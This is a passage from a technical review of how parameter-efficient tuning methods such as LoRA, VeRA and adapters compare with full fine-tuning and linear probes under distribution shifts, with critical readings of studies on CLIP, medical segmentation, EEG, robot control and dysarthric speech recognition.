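However, the experiment doesn't isolate that cause, because it tested LoRA only at the unusually high rank of 256. If a low-rank LoRA had matched VeRA, the lesson would be to use a smaller LoRA, whereas a worse result would suggest that VeRA's frozen random matrices themselves help.

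The learning rate could also account for the difference. Rashid and colleagues give a single rate, 0.001, and mention no separate search for each method. This rate was high enough for VeRA to learn. On Kvasir, 50 passes in batches of 16 make 4,000 training steps, over which Adam could move an entry of VeRA's vectors by up to about 4. But 0.001 is ten times the rate Imam and colleagues chose for LoRA at rank 16. In language models, Shuttleworth and colleagues found that LoRA forgets more at high learning rates. Training steps that are too large might produce a LoRA that gains clean accuracy but transfers poorly to corrupted clips. Measuring the size of each trained update, or trying several rates for each method, would help separate the effects.

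The study reports no repeated runs or error bars. This matters more for VeRA than for most methods because its random seed determines which feature directions the update can respond to. With a different seed, the update might respond better or worse to the features that smoke leaves intact.

The CholecT50 results are also imprecise, because the test set contains only five videos. A 34-point improvement on one of them, with no change on the other four, would produce the whole 6.85-point rise in clean accuracy. The 25.7-point rise in Mean-C is more reliable, because at least two videos must have improved. Even a jump from 0% to 100% on one video would add only 20 points. It is unclear whether the model classified frames or short segments. Rashid and colleagues count five test clips, but accuracy over five clips would have to be a multiple of 20%, so the 47.06% must refer to one of these smaller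 units.

The results of the two studies can't be compared directly. RobustMedCLIP puts LoRA in the attention layers of a transformer, while RobustEndoCLIP puts VeRA on the last layer of a ResNet. The studies also use different images, corruptions and label budgets, and report different metrics. Imam and colleagues didn't test VeRA, full fine-tuning or a linear probe on their own data.

A linear probe is the most important missing control for RobustEndoCLIP too. HecVLP and PeskaVLP, the other surgical models in the main comparison, were given no labels, yet HecVLP reached 44.41% clean accuracy on CholecT50, within 3 points of RobustEndoCLIP. Tuning both on the same 16% would be a fairer test, as would training every weight in SurgVLP's last layer. The study supports using some clean labels over none, and VeRA over a rank-256 LoRA trained at the same rate. It doesn't show that VeRA makes a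 surgical model more robust than an ordinary classifier trained on the same labels.

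## How tuning methods compare on natural shifts and corruptions

Studies that compare tuning methods on the same labels disagree about whether training fewer parameters preserves more accuracy under shift, and parameter count explains little of the disagreement. On natural shifts with 16 images per class, a linear probe, LoRA and full tuning of the image encoder perform almost equally well if training stops at a good point. On corruptions, LoRA usually lost a little less accuracy than full fine-tuning in one medical study. In another, it lost nearly twice as much as full fine-tuning, though it had probably not finished learning the task.

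### Natural shifts with 16 images per class

Zanella and Ben Ayed brought LoRA to few-shot classification with CLIP in *Low-Rank Few-Shot Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2024). Their method is usually called CLIP-LoRA. Most earlier few-shot methods trained prompts or small adapters and left CLIP's weights unchanged. In *Enabling Validation for Robust Few-Shot Recognition* (2025), Wang, Liu and Kong compared LoRA with more than a dozen other methods. They followed the CLIP-LoRA implementation and adapted only the image encoder. They tuned CLIP with a ViT-B/16 image encoder on 16 photographs from each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. In the table, ID is accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images, and OOD is average accuracy over ImageNet-V2, Sketch, A and R.

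| Method | What it trains | ID | OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot, simple prompts | Nothing | 66.75% | 57.15% |
| Zero-shot, CuPL | Nothing (a language model writes the prompts) | 69.64% | 60.04% |
| CoOp | Soft prompt for the text encoder | 71.69% | 59.24% |
| VPT shallow | Soft prompt at the image encoder's input | 72.75% | 60.80% |
| VPT deep | Soft prompts at every layer of the image encoder | 72.78% | 59.12% |
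| CLIP-Adapter | Two small layers after the encoder | 71.61% | 58.03% |
| LoRA | Low-rank updates in the image encoder | 72.89% | 60.63% |
| Linear probe | A classifier on frozen features | 73.36% | 60.53% |
| Few-shot fine-tuning | The whole image encoder and a classifier | 72.82% | 60.66% |
| FLYP | Both encoders, with CLIP's own contrastive loss | 74.33% | 58.24% |

LoRA, the linear probe and few-shot fine-tuning are within 0.13 points of each other OOD and 0.54 points ID. The probe has about 512,000 weights (1,000 classes times 512 features), while the image encoder has about 86 million. This gap in the number of trained parameters had almost no effect on robustness.

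Methods of the same type differed more. VPT deep and VPT shallow both train soft prompts and had the same ID accuracy, but VPT deep's OOD accuracy was 1.7 points lower. FLYP had the best ID accuracy in the table and nearly the worst OOD accuracy. Its training on labelled images lowered ImageNet-A accuracy from the untuned model's 47.53% to 45.75%.

Better prompts alone account for much of tuning's apparent gain in robustness. LoRA gained 6.1 points ID and 3.5 OOD over simple prompts, but 3.3 points ID and only 0.6 OOD over CuPL, which uses no labelled images. Comparing a tuned model only with a zero-shot model that uses simple prompts can therefore overstate the benefit of tuning.

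Extra labels also improved ID accuracy more reliably than OOD accuracy. From 4 to 16 shots, LoRA's accuracy rose from 70.62% to 72.89% ID and from 59.88% to 60.63% OOD. FLYP's ID accuracy rose from 71.80% to 74.33%, but its OOD accuracy fell from 59.17% to 58.24%. CoOp's ID accuracy also rose while its OOD accuracy fell. The additional photographs all come from ImageNet's own distribution, so some methods fit that distribution more closely and become less accurate on sketches and renditions.

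### Deciding when to stop training

Wang and colleagues call the table's scores for the tuned methods over-optimistic because they used the ID test images for validation, as much earlier research had done. Engineers normally decide when to stop training and which settings to use by testing the model on a validation set of labelled images kept out of training, but few-shot tasks rarely have labelled images to spare.

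LoRA's last checkpoint, saved at the end of training, scored 56.55% OOD, lower than the untuned model. That makes it a poor choice, even though it is the obvious one without validation.

They instead validate on web images. They search LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned images, for captions that contain the class names, and set aside about 50 images per class. These images need no manual labelling, but some don't show the right class. For example, a search for "lemon" also finds a lemon-yellow umbrella.

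Using accuracy on the web images alone doesn't work for CLIP. That accuracy falls as the model adapts to ImageNet, so the best checkpoint appears to be the untuned one. Accuracy on the few-shot training images has the opposite problem. It keeps rising as the model overfits, and therefore favours the last checkpoint. Wang and colleagues combine the two in a score called gF1. For checkpoint $t$, let $\Delta^{\text{train}}_t$ be its training accuracy minus the lowest training accuracy of any checkpoint, and $\Delta^{\text{web}}_t$ the same for the web images. Then

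$$\text{gF1}_t = \frac{2\,\Delta^{\text{train}}_t\,\Delta^{\text{web}}_t}{\Delta^{\text{train}}_t+\Delta^{\text{web}}_t}$$

This is the harmonic mean, which is high only if both numbers are. In an example with invented figures, it picks epoch 3 (an epoch is one pass through the training images):

| Epoch | Training accuracy | Web accuracy | $\Delta^{\text{train}}$ | $\Delta^{\text{web}}$ | gF1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
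| 0 | 70% | 40% | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| 3 | 80% | 39% | 10 | 4 | 5.7 |
| 10 | 90% | 37% | 20 | 2 | 3.6 |
| 50 | 100% | 35% | 30 | 0 | 0 |

Wang and colleagues prove that any checkpoint that beats the chosen one on one measure is worse on the other. This guarantee is modest because it covers only the training and web images, and all four checkpoints in the example would satisfy it. The experiments are better evidence. Each pair in the next table gives ID accuracy, then OOD accuracy.

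| Method | Last checkpoint | Checkpoint chosen by gF1 |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 71.53%, 56.55% | 72.84%, 60.66% |
| VPT shallow | 72.60%, 57.46% | 72.43%, 60.74% |
| CMLP (a linear probe that also trains on text) | 73.16%, 59.32% | 72.49%, 60.66% |
| Few-shot fine-tuning | 72.32%, 59.33% | 72.58%, 60.94% |
| FLYP | 73.89%, 58.15% | 73.63%, 59.48% |

At the last checkpoint, LoRA is 2.8 points less robust than tuning the whole encoder. Choosing checkpoints with gF1 reduces the difference to 0.3 points. For LoRA, the choice of checkpoint mattered far more than switching to another tuning method would have.

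A large clean validation set would have worked almost as well as gF1 for choosing checkpoints. LoRA reached 60.63% OOD accuracy when Wang and colleagues chose its checkpoint with ImageNet's test images, and 60.66% when they used gF1. Unlike the validation set, gF1 needs no extra labelled examples of the task, but it does need relevant public images, which Wang and colleagues acknowledge may not exist in highly specialised fields. Surgical video is likely to be one of these fields.

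The method also doesn't always find the most robust checkpoint. With DINOv2, gF1 chose one with 77.73% ID accuracy and 58.50% OOD accuracy. Validating on web images alone gave 77.32% ID and 59.89% OOD, a trade-off many users would prefer.

### Training part of the encoder

The same score can choose how much of the encoder to train. A ViT-B/16 has 12 blocks, one after another, and Wang and colleagues tuned only the last few while freezing the rest. Choosing the checkpoint by gF1 in every case, they found:

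| Part trained | ID | OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier only | 71.52% | 60.65% |
| Classifier and last block | 72.30% | 61.17% |
| Classifier and last 4 blocks | 73.35% | 61.80% |
| Classifier and last 8 blocks | 73.03% | 61.02% |
| Classifier and whole encoder | 72.58% | 60.94% |

CLIP was most robust with four blocks trained. These hold about 28 million parameters, a third of the encoder, so this is hardly parameter-efficient. DINOv2 had its highest OOD accuracy with only the last block trained. Training more blocks raised its ID accuracy from 77.2% to about 78% but lowered its OOD accuracy from 60.6% to about 59%. DINOv2's classifier started from random weights, while CLIP's started from text vectors. This may explain the difference, since Kumar and colleagues' theory predicts more feature distortion when the starting classifier is poor.

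Wang and colleagues built their full method, VEST, on this result. It works in three stages:

1. Tune different numbers of blocks and use gF1 to choose how many to train. For CLIP on ImageNet, this is four.
2. Train those blocks on the few-shot images together with about 500 web images per class.
3. Continue training them on the few-shot images alone.

VEST reached 75.39% ID accuracy and 64.24% OOD accuracy, better than every method in the first table on both. The second stage produced most of the OOD gain, raising accuracy from 61.80% to 63.60%, and the third produced most of the ID gain, from 73.56% to 75.39%. The order probably matters because the web images are numerous and varied but badly labelled, so the model first learns from their variety, and training on clean examples then corrects the errors they introduce. Training took 3.9 hours on one GPU, compared with 0.4 hours without the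 web images.

VEST uses up to 500,000 web images in addition to the 16,000 labelled photographs, so its lead over LoRA is weak evidence about which parameters to train. SWAT, an earlier method that trains the whole encoder on the same web images, reached 63.35% OOD. The web images may also contain examples of the shifts in the test. VEST scored 4.7 points higher on ImageNet-Sketch than tuning the same four blocks without the web images, but only 0.9 points higher on ImageNet-A. A web search for a class name probably returns some drawings, but it does not select for photographs that classifiers get wrong.

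Web images can lower OOD accuracy when suitable ones are scarce or unlike the test data. On satellite photographs from other continents, tuning a few blocks on the labelled images alone reached 30.19% OOD accuracy, compared with 27.84% for VEST. On Living17, which tests on unfamiliar subtypes of 17 kinds of animal, VEST raised ID accuracy from 89.77% to 96.77%, but OOD accuracy fell from 93.71% to 92.12%.

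### Adapters and full fine-tuning in 2023

In 2023, Chen and colleagues compared tuning methods on a model that combines CLIP's image encoder with a language model, using 20 kinds of image corruption and 35 kinds of text corruption. They concluded that adapters often kept a larger share of their clean performance than full fine-tuning did. They also found that neither more tuning data nor more trainable parameters guaranteed greater robustness.

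Multiplying their relative robustness scores by clean accuracy gives the accuracy left under image corruptions at the highest severity:

| Test | Full fine-tuning | Single adapter | Single LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 (questions about photographs) | 56.6% | 56.0% | 55.4% |
| GQA (questions that need several steps) | 49.1% | 44.7% | 43.9% |
| NLVR² (true or false statements about two photographs) | 66.0% | 66.5% | 66.3% |

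"Single" means that one set of added parameters was used for all the tasks. On images, the adapter's advantage over full fine-tuning is tiny or absent. The evidence for adapters is stronger on altered text, such as questions with typing errors. With altered text, the adapter kept 50.7% accuracy on VQAv2, compared with 49.2% for full fine-tuning, even though its clean accuracy was lower.

Sharing parameters between tasks had a larger effect than the choice between adapters and LoRA. On GQA, LoRA kept 91.2% of its clean accuracy under image corruption when each task had its own module, and 82.6% when the tasks shared one. But separate modules failed on NLVR², where LoRA scored 51.3% on clean images, barely above the 50% expected by chance. The separate modules had three times as many trainable parameters as the shared one, so a lack of capacity can't explain the failure.

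As Chen and colleagues increased the tuning data from 20% to 100% of the training set, clean performance rose and relative robustness tended to fall. Accuracy under corruption can still improve when this happens. For example, if a model's clean accuracy rises from 50% to 60% while its relative robustness falls from 90% to 88%, its accuracy under corruption rises from 45% to 52.8%.

### LoRA in medical segmentation

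In *MedFM-Robust*, Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026) judged LoRA much less favourably. They tuned MedSAM and SAM-Med2D, two models that outline structures in medical images and are derived from SAM, a general segmentation model. The five tests covered skin lesions, brain tumours, bowel growths, and two structures at the back of the eye. After tuning the models on clean images, they tested them on common corruptions and on others specific to medicine, such as light reflections in endoscopy.

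The score is intersection over union (IoU), the area shared by the predicted and true outlines divided by the total area they cover. It runs from 0 to 1. IoU fell by an average of 0.048 with LoRA and 0.025 with full fine-tuning across both models and all corruptions. This difference grew with the severity of the corruption. Cui and colleagues conclude that parameter-efficient methods may sacrifice robustness for efficiency.

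Their detailed results point to a narrower problem. Averaging the five tests gives the following figures for the common corruptions:

| Model and tuning | Clean IoU | Fall under corruption | IoU left |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedSAM, full | 0.910 | 0.021 | 0.889 |
| MedSAM, decoder only | 0.898 | 0.022 | 0.876 |
| MedSAM, LoRA | 0.833 | 0.025 | 0.808 |
| SAM-Med2D, full | 0.896 | 0.019 | 0.877 |
| SAM-Med2D, adapter | 0.880 | 0.029 | 0.851 |
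| SAM-Med2D, decoder only | 0.861 | 0.032 | 0.829 |
| SAM-Med2D, LoRA | 0.767 | 0.051 | 0.716 |

LoRA's larger problem is its score on clean images. On SAM-Med2D, that score was 0.13 below full fine-tuning's, a gap four times the difference in how far the two methods' scores fell under corruption. Tuning only the decoder, the small part of the network that draws the outline, also trains far fewer parameters than full fine-tuning. On MedSAM, it was almost as robust as full fine-tuning, with its score falling only 0.001 more under corruption.

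LoRA's poor average for MedSAM is due to a single test, the optic disc, where IoU fell by 0.048 with LoRA and 0.011 with full fine-tuning. On the other four tests together, IoU fell slightly less with LoRA (0.020) than with full fine-tuning (0.024). The "nearly double" result therefore depends mostly on SAM-Med2D and the optic disc test.

The same benchmark tested LoRA on visual grounding, where a vision-language model must draw a box around whatever the user describes. The medical model MedGemma fell from 65.4% correct on clean images to 22.3% on corrupted ones. Untuned models were mostly more stable at captioning and answering questions, which Cui and colleagues take as a sign that fine-tuning trades robustness for performance. But they didn't try another tuning method for grounding, so the cause could be the task itself, since drawing an accurate box leaves less room for error than writing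 a rough caption. Untuned models weren't always stable either. Gemini-2.5-flash fell from 67.0% to 30.9% when answering questions.

### Why the corruption studies disagree

The choice of metric doesn't explain the disagreement. Cui and colleagues report the absolute fall in IoU and Chen and colleagues report a ratio, but LoRA still trails full fine-tuning after converting the segmentation results to relative robustness. On SAM-Med2D, LoRA kept 93.4% of its clean score and full fine-tuning kept 97.9%.

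The tasks probably explain part of it. A model can answer many questions about a photograph from the wording alone. When Chen and colleagues replaced the images with blank ones, the adapted models kept more than half of their clean accuracy on all three question-answering and reasoning datasets. The methods also mainly tuned the language model, so they worked with similar image features. Segmentation, by contrast, depends on the exact position of edges, and blur and noise damage edges directly.

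The part of a segmentation model that an engineer trains may also matter. Li, Chen and C. (2026), in *RobustMedSAM*, report that SAM's image encoder holds most of its medical knowledge, while its decoder largely determines how robust it is to corruption. If so, comparing methods only by their number of trainable parameters would miss the main difference between them, which is where those parameters are. *When Adaptation Hurts* (2026) also points out that MedSAM relies on the user to draw a box around the region of interest. An accurate box would locate the region even in a poor image, which could make all the tuning methods appear more robust.

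Rank could contribute, but there is too little published detail to tell, because Cui and colleagues report a rank of 16 for visual grounding and don't report one for segmentation. The amount of tuning data probably doesn't explain LoRA's poor result, because full fine-tuning used the same images. Neither study was strictly few-shot.

The learning rate is the most likely reason for LoRA's low clean scores. Cui and colleagues state one rate, 0.0001, for all their segmentation tuning. LoRA usually needs a higher rate than full fine-tuning, so a shared rate can leave it undertrained. LoRA did worse than decoder-only tuning on every test, which is consistent with undertraining. If LoRA updated only the encoder, the unchanged decoder could also have lowered its scores.

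*MoPET* (Doerrich, Würtinger and colleagues, 2026) gave the methods different learning rates and found the opposite ranking in most comparisons. It used 0.001 for the parameter-efficient methods and 0.0001 for full fine-tuning. It trained models on clean images from 12 medical datasets and tested them on MedMNIST-C, randomly assigning each test image one corruption or none. The table gives the fall in accuracy, in percentage points, for three pretrained image encoders.

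| Method | Parameters trained | CLIP | DINO | DINOv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FourierFT | About 14,000 | 9.65 | 8.20 | 6.59 |
| BOFT | 103,000 | 7.08 | 6.77 | 6.51 |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 296,000 | 6.19 | 6.14 | 5.02 |
| AdaptFormer | 1.2 million | 14.83 | 19.94 | 29.91 |
| Full fine-tuning | 86 million | 7.72 | 7.12 | 4.52 |

FourierFT trains a few frequencies of the weight update, BOFT rotates the existing weights, and AdaptFormer adds small layers. (The parameter count for FourierFT comes from its published share of the model, 0.016%. The count printed beside that share is ten times smaller and doesn't match it.)

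LoRA lost less accuracy on corrupted images than full fine-tuning did with CLIP and DINO, but half a point more with DINOv3. Its clean accuracy was higher with all three. With DINOv3, LoRA scored 88.97% on clean images and full fine-tuning 86.50%, so LoRA should still have been about 2 points ahead on corrupted images. The loss did not consistently rise or fall with the number of trained parameters. FourierFT trained the fewest parameters and lost more accuracy than LoRA every time. AdaptFormer trained four times as many as LoRA and did far worse than any other method, perhaps because Doerrich and colleagues put it in the attention layers, while its designers put it beside the feed-forward layers.

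Here full fine-tuning may have been the method with unsuitable settings, so these results don't establish that LoRA is inherently more robust. Doerrich and colleagues took the full fine-tuning results for CLIP and DINO from earlier work and don't describe a search for that method's best learning rate. Unsuitable settings may also explain why VeRA beat LoRA in RobustEndoCLIP, which used a single learning rate for both.

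### Calibration in language models

A model that makes mistakes under shift is less dangerous if its confidence falls when it is likely to be wrong. Fine-tuning often makes models overconfident, especially on small datasets. In *Bayesian-LoRA*, Lin, Guan and colleagues (2026) try to prevent this by replacing LoRA's two fixed matrices, $A$ and $B$, with probability distributions. The model draws several versions of the matrices, makes a prediction with each, and averages the results, so its confidence is lower when the predictions disagree.

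Lin and colleagues tested the method on language models with 7 to 30 billion parameters. They measured expected calibration error, which is the average gap between a model's stated confidence and its share of correct answers, calculated across groups of answers with similar confidence. A model that is 90% confident and right 70% of the time has an error of 20 points. They report that the method reduced this error by up to 84% compared with ordinary LoRA, but added about 420,000 parameters and took 1.2 times the resources to train.

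Bayesian-LoRA claims only that its accuracy remains competitive, both on in-distribution data and under shift. The method's mathematics suggests the same, because its average update has the same low-rank form as LoRA's and can therefore represent the same functions. What changes is mainly how training reaches them. The paper is thus a reason to report calibration alongside OOD accuracy, but it gives little support to the idea that changing the form of LoRA will improve accuracy.

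### Full and head-only tuning for brain recordings

Electroencephalography (EEG) records electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, and its signals are noisy even in good conditions. *Beyond Accuracy* (Širca, Alimardani and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of tuning six EEG foundation models on ten datasets. Full fine-tuning changed every parameter, while head-only tuning trained a classifier on frozen features. The study used balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each class, so always predicting the most common class gives no advantage.

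Head-only tuning scored lower than full tuning for every model. Its average scores ranged from 0.432 to 0.633, while the best fully tuned model reached 0.707. EEGNet, a 3,400-parameter network that Širca and colleagues trained from scratch, scored 0.647, higher than any model with head-only tuning.

Much of the head-only deficit came from the usual practice of averaging the features from all electrodes and moments into one vector, which discards where and when something happened. Keeping the features separate improved the head-only score of every model tested, and a control with a classifier of equal size showed that the extra parameters weren't the reason. When a frozen backbone gives poor results, it's therefore worth checking how its features are passed to the classifier before blaming the backbone.

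The main robustness tests used only fully tuned models, so we can't tell from them whether freezing the backbone protects against noise. The models' ranking changed with the type of corruption. BrainOmni lost the least accuracy under strong added noise (6.3 points, compared with 11.9 to 20.1 for the others) but the most when each electrode had a 50% chance of failing (12.8 points).

Even that result depended on how the researchers simulated a failed electrode, which was by replacing its signal with zeros. When they removed the electrode from the input instead, BrainOmni lost only 2.4 points. The model had most of the information it needed but handled the zeros badly, so changing how the software reports a broken sensor might help more than further tuning.

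### Variation between samples, seeds and patients

A few-shot result depends partly on which examples the researcher draws. Wang and colleagues repeated their ImageNet experiments with three different sets of 16 images per class. The standard deviation of average OOD accuracy was 0.09 points for LoRA, 0.16 for the linear probe and 0.28 for CoOp. LoRA averaged 60.63% and the probe 60.37%, but three draws are too few to be confident in that difference.

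These deviations are small partly because ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so a lucky draw for one class tends to offset an unlucky draw for another. If the classes vary independently, the deviation shrinks with the square root of their number, so a task with ten classes would vary about ten times as much. LoRA's deviation would rise from 0.09 points to roughly 0.9, and CoOp's from 0.28 to 2.8. Many differences between methods in this field are smaller than that.

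Results also vary between runs on the same training images, because the random seed changes the starting weights and the order of the examples. On BreastMNIST, which has 546 training images, Doerrich and colleagues found a standard deviation of 3.57 points over three runs for full fine-tuning and 0.74 for LoRA. On RetinaMNIST, with 1,080 images, the figures were 2.88 and 2.43. Tuning fewer parameters may make training more predictable on small datasets, which would be useful even where average accuracy is no better. But on OCTMNIST, which has nearly 100,000 training images, AdaptFormer, another parameter-efficient method, had a standard deviation of 5.42 points, compared with 1.99 for full fine-tuning.

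Cui and colleagues don't report repeated runs for segmentation. For MedSAM, the average IoU under common corruptions fell by 0.004 more with LoRA than with full fine-tuning, a difference that another seed could plausibly reverse. The difference of 0.032 for SAM-Med2D is less likely to be due to chance.

In medicine, variation between patients can be larger than variation from the choice of frames or seed. Širca and colleagues split each EEG dataset ten ways, always testing on people who were not in the training data. For seizure detection, the standard deviation of balanced accuracy across the ten splits was between 0.085 and 0.155, depending on the model, while the overall averages of the best six models differed by only 0.06. Redrawing frames from the same few operations, or changing the seed, would miss this variation, so a hospital choosing between tuning methods would need to repeat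 the comparison with different groups of patients.

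## Tuning on a few examples from the shifted conditions

Tuning on examples of the shift, such as images from a moved camera or recordings of a new user's voice, can bring very large gains. One of the largest came from training about 4,000 parameters. But the gains depend heavily on the kind of shift, and several of the studies report little about how the adapted model performs in the original condition.

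### A robot with a moved camera

A vision-language-action (VLA) model takes camera images and a written instruction and produces robot movements. Li and colleagues adapted $\pi_{0.5}$, a VLA model that consists of an image encoder, a language model and a part that generates the movements. They tested it on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with four suites of ten tasks each. The untuned model succeeded in 48.5% of attempts when the camera was in new positions. Moving the camera changes where objects appear in the image but not what the robot should do with them, so they suspected that the visual features were causing the failures and kept the rest of the model frozen.

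The image encoder describes each patch of the image with a token, a vector of 2,048 features. Feature token modulation (FTM) rescales and shifts these features:

$$\hat{F} = (1+\gamma)\odot F + \beta$$

$F$ has one row per token, and the trained vectors $\gamma$ and $\beta$ have 2,048 entries each, or 4,096 numbers in total. The same two vectors apply to every token of every image. For example, with $\gamma = (0.5,\ 0)$ and $\beta = (0,\ 1)$, a token with features $(2,\ -1)$ becomes $(3,\ 0)$. The second method, feature linear adaptation (FLA), is LoRA restricted to the linear layers of the image encoder. At rank 16 it trains 4.7 million numbers.

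For each task, the model trained on a single human demonstration in the new condition. A demonstration is a sequence of images and movements, so it contains many more training examples than one labelled photograph. The table gives success rates under four kinds of shift.

| Method | Numbers trained | Viewpoint | Lighting | Texture | Blur and fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | – | 48.5% | 96.2% | 96.0% | 93.5% |
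| FTM | 4,096 | 87.1% | 96.0% | 96.0% | 93.6% |
| FLA | 4.7 million | 90.8% | 96.8% | 97.1% | 94.6% |
| LoRA | 467 million | 90.3% | 96.5% | 97.2% | 94.5% |

(Li and colleagues label the last column "noise", but the five effects they list for it are four kinds of blur and fog.)

FTM's whole gain comes from the new viewpoints. The other shifts had barely harmed the model, so these results don't show whether FTM could correct them. FLA and LoRA are effectively tied, because their half-point difference is well within chance for 40 tasks with 50 attempts each. On the suite of longest tasks, FTM, the smallest update, reached only 70.0%, compared with 77.5% for FLA.

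The LoRA baseline has 467 million parameters, but a rank-16 update to the entire language model would take only about 20 million, based on the dimensions that Li and colleagues give. The baseline probably trained other weights in full, so the hundredfold saving is partly due to comparison with an unusually large version of LoRA.

A third method, which trained 131,000 parameters as extra prompt tokens, averaged 75.1% across the four shifts, below the untuned model's 83.6%, though Li and colleagues describe the result as a modest improvement. FTM averaged 93.2% with one thirty-second as many trained parameters, so where the parameters acted mattered more than how many there were. (The printed FTM average of 90.5% doesn't match its four scores.)

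These comparisons cover only the shifted conditions, not success from the original camera position after adaptation. An operator whose camera moves back and forth could switch $\gamma$ and $\beta$ off for the original position, but would have to do so at the right times. Li and colleagues also tried FLA on five tasks with a real robot arm. They describe its success as consistent but give no success rates.

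### Why a small correction might suffice

Li and colleagues support their results with a mathematical argument. Let $z$ be the visual features and $g(z)$ the resulting probability distribution over movements. The argument makes three assumptions:

1. A small change in the features changes the behaviour only slightly: $d_{\text{TV}}(g(z), g(z')) \le L\,\|z - z'\|$. The total variation distance $d_{\text{TV}}$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of movements.
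2. The correct movements are the same in both conditions.
3. A scale and an offset, or a low-rank change to the weights, can bring the shifted features close to the original ones.

Suppose that a correction $A$ brings the shifted features to within a root-mean-square distance $\epsilon$ of a reference point $z^\star$. The first assumption then gives

$$\mathbb{E}\; d_{\text{TV}}\big(g(A(z)),\ g(z^\star)\big) \le L\epsilon$$

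For FLA, let $\Delta W^\star$ be the ideal weight change and $\sigma_i$ its singular values, from largest to smallest. The best rank-$r$ approximation leaves a squared error of $\sum_{i>r}\sigma_i^2$, so a low rank is enough if the singular values fall quickly.

The proof's third assumption already contains most of its conclusion. A more serious flaw is that the reference point $z^\star$ is the average of the original features over all images. FTM could satisfy the bound with zero error $\epsilon$ by setting $\gamma = -1$ and $\beta = z^\star$, but this would turn every token into $z^\star$ and leave the robot with no information about what is in the image. A useful proof would compare each image's features with those of the same scene from the old viewpoint.

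The experiment is therefore much better evidence than the theorem, but it doesn't show that FTM returns the features to their original values, because training optimised the movements and not the match between features. The vector $\beta$ adds the same signal to every token, and the frozen layers may respond to it much as they would to an extra instruction.

### One demonstration of one task

If a robot has to see each task demonstrated from a new viewpoint, forty tasks need forty demonstrations. In *Domain Arithmetic*, Kang, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried to adapt a model to the new viewpoint across a whole set of tasks by demonstrating just one. With ordinary tuning, the model did well on the demonstrated task but poorly on the others, because most of the weight change was related to the task and little of it to the viewpoint.

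Their method, DART, tries to subtract the part that concerns the task. It tunes the base model $\theta_0$ twice on the same task, once with a demonstration in the new condition and once with one from the original condition, which the base model's training data usually include. The difference between the two weight changes is the domain vector:

$$\delta = (\theta_{\text{new}} - \theta_0) - (\theta_{\text{old}} - \theta_0)$$

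DART then adds $\delta$ to the base model. For example, if a model had one weight for the task and one for the camera, tuning might change them by $(3,\ 1)$ in the new condition and $(3,\ 0)$ in the old one. The difference, $(0,\ 1)$, would leave the task weight unchanged. Real weight changes also contain noise, and subtracting one noisy change from another adds to it. DART therefore drops the directions in the old-condition change that align poorly with the new-condition change before it subtracts. It also gives less weight to domain vectors that look unreliable.

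Kang and colleagues report that DART beat other one-shot methods in simulation and on real robots, including after a switch to a different robot arm. Their stated goal is performance in the new environment, but they also tested ordinary one-shot tuning at the original viewpoint. There, the model was again better at the demonstrated task than at the others.

Similar shifts also produced similar weight changes. The changes for two viewpoint shifts aligned, and tuning on a new viewpoint plus camera noise partly reused the directions found by tuning on each shift alone. This suggests that an operator might reuse one correction for related conditions.

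Their evidence that the task and condition parts add together is weaker. They took 16 weight changes from four tasks and four conditions, and estimated each one by adding its task average to its condition average and subtracting the overall average. This estimate aligned with the true change better than either average did. But by their definitions, each average includes the change being tested. Even if all 16 changes were equally large and unrelated, the combined estimate would have an alignment of 0.66 and a single average would have 0.50. Leaving the tested change out of the averages would give a fairer result.

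### Simulating the disturbance

Clean demonstrations can also serve as examples of a shift if the engineer can simulate the shift during training. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) did this in *RobustVLA* with $\pi_0$, an earlier model in the same family. Their training loss has three parts: the ordinary loss, the loss after adding the most harmful small error to the demonstrated movements, and the loss after altering the images or instructions while leaving the correct movements unchanged.

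At each step, the method must choose which disturbance to train on. It picks the disturbance $i$ with the highest value of

$$r_i + \alpha\sqrt{\frac{\log n}{n_i}}$$

Here $r_i$ measures how much the disturbance raises the loss, $n$ is the number of steps so far, and $n_i$ is the number of times the method has chosen $i$. The first term favours harmful disturbances, and the second favours those the method has rarely chosen. Replacing this rule lowered average success under disturbance by 7.3 points.

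On a real robot arm, Guo and colleagues used 25 demonstrations for each of four tasks and then tested under physical disturbances such as a neon light and faulty motor calibration. Averaged over the tasks, RobustVLA's success rate was 65.6 points higher than that of $\pi_0$ tuned on the same demonstrations. The first task also had tests with more data:

| Demonstrations | $\pi_0$ | RobustVLA |
|---|---|---|
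| 25 | 37.5% | 92.5% |
| 50 | 60.0% | 92.5% |
| 100 | 65.0% | 95.0% |

Ordinary demonstrations helped $\pi_0$, but even 100 of them didn't replace simulated disturbances.

This study did measure performance in the original condition. On LIBERO, clean success fell only from 96.0% to 95.5%, while average success under 17 disturbances rose from 62.6% to 76.6%. On the real robot, every method reached 100% without disturbances, so those tasks may be too easy to reveal a small drop in clean success. Most of the LIBERO gain came from disturbances that the model was trained on. Success under external force, which was not included in training, rose from 37.1% to 40.8%.

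### One patient's speech

Dysarthria, slurred or weak speech caused by poor muscle control, is a distribution shift for a speech recogniser trained on typical voices. In *Choosing a PEFT Variant for Per-Patient Dysarthric ASR*, Muller, Tóth and Roberts (2026) tuned recognisers for one Hungarian man with severe dysarthria after a stroke. They used about 33 minutes of his speech for training and 107 other utterances for testing. The table gives the character error rate for a version of OpenAI's Whisper already tuned on Hungarian. This rate is the number of wrong, missing and added characters divided by the number of characters in the correct text.

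| Method | Numbers trained | Character error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned | – | 29.46% |
| VeRA | 590,000 | 29.07% |
| LoHA | 15.7 million | 23.99% |
| LoRA | 15.7 million | 13.92% |
| DoRA | 16.2 million | 13.74% |
| Full fine-tuning | 1.54 billion | 11.43% |

LoHA combines two low-rank updates by multiplying them entry by entry. It trained as many parameters as LoRA but reduced error by only about a third as much. LoRA and DoRA tied when Muller and colleagues repeated the runs with three seeds.

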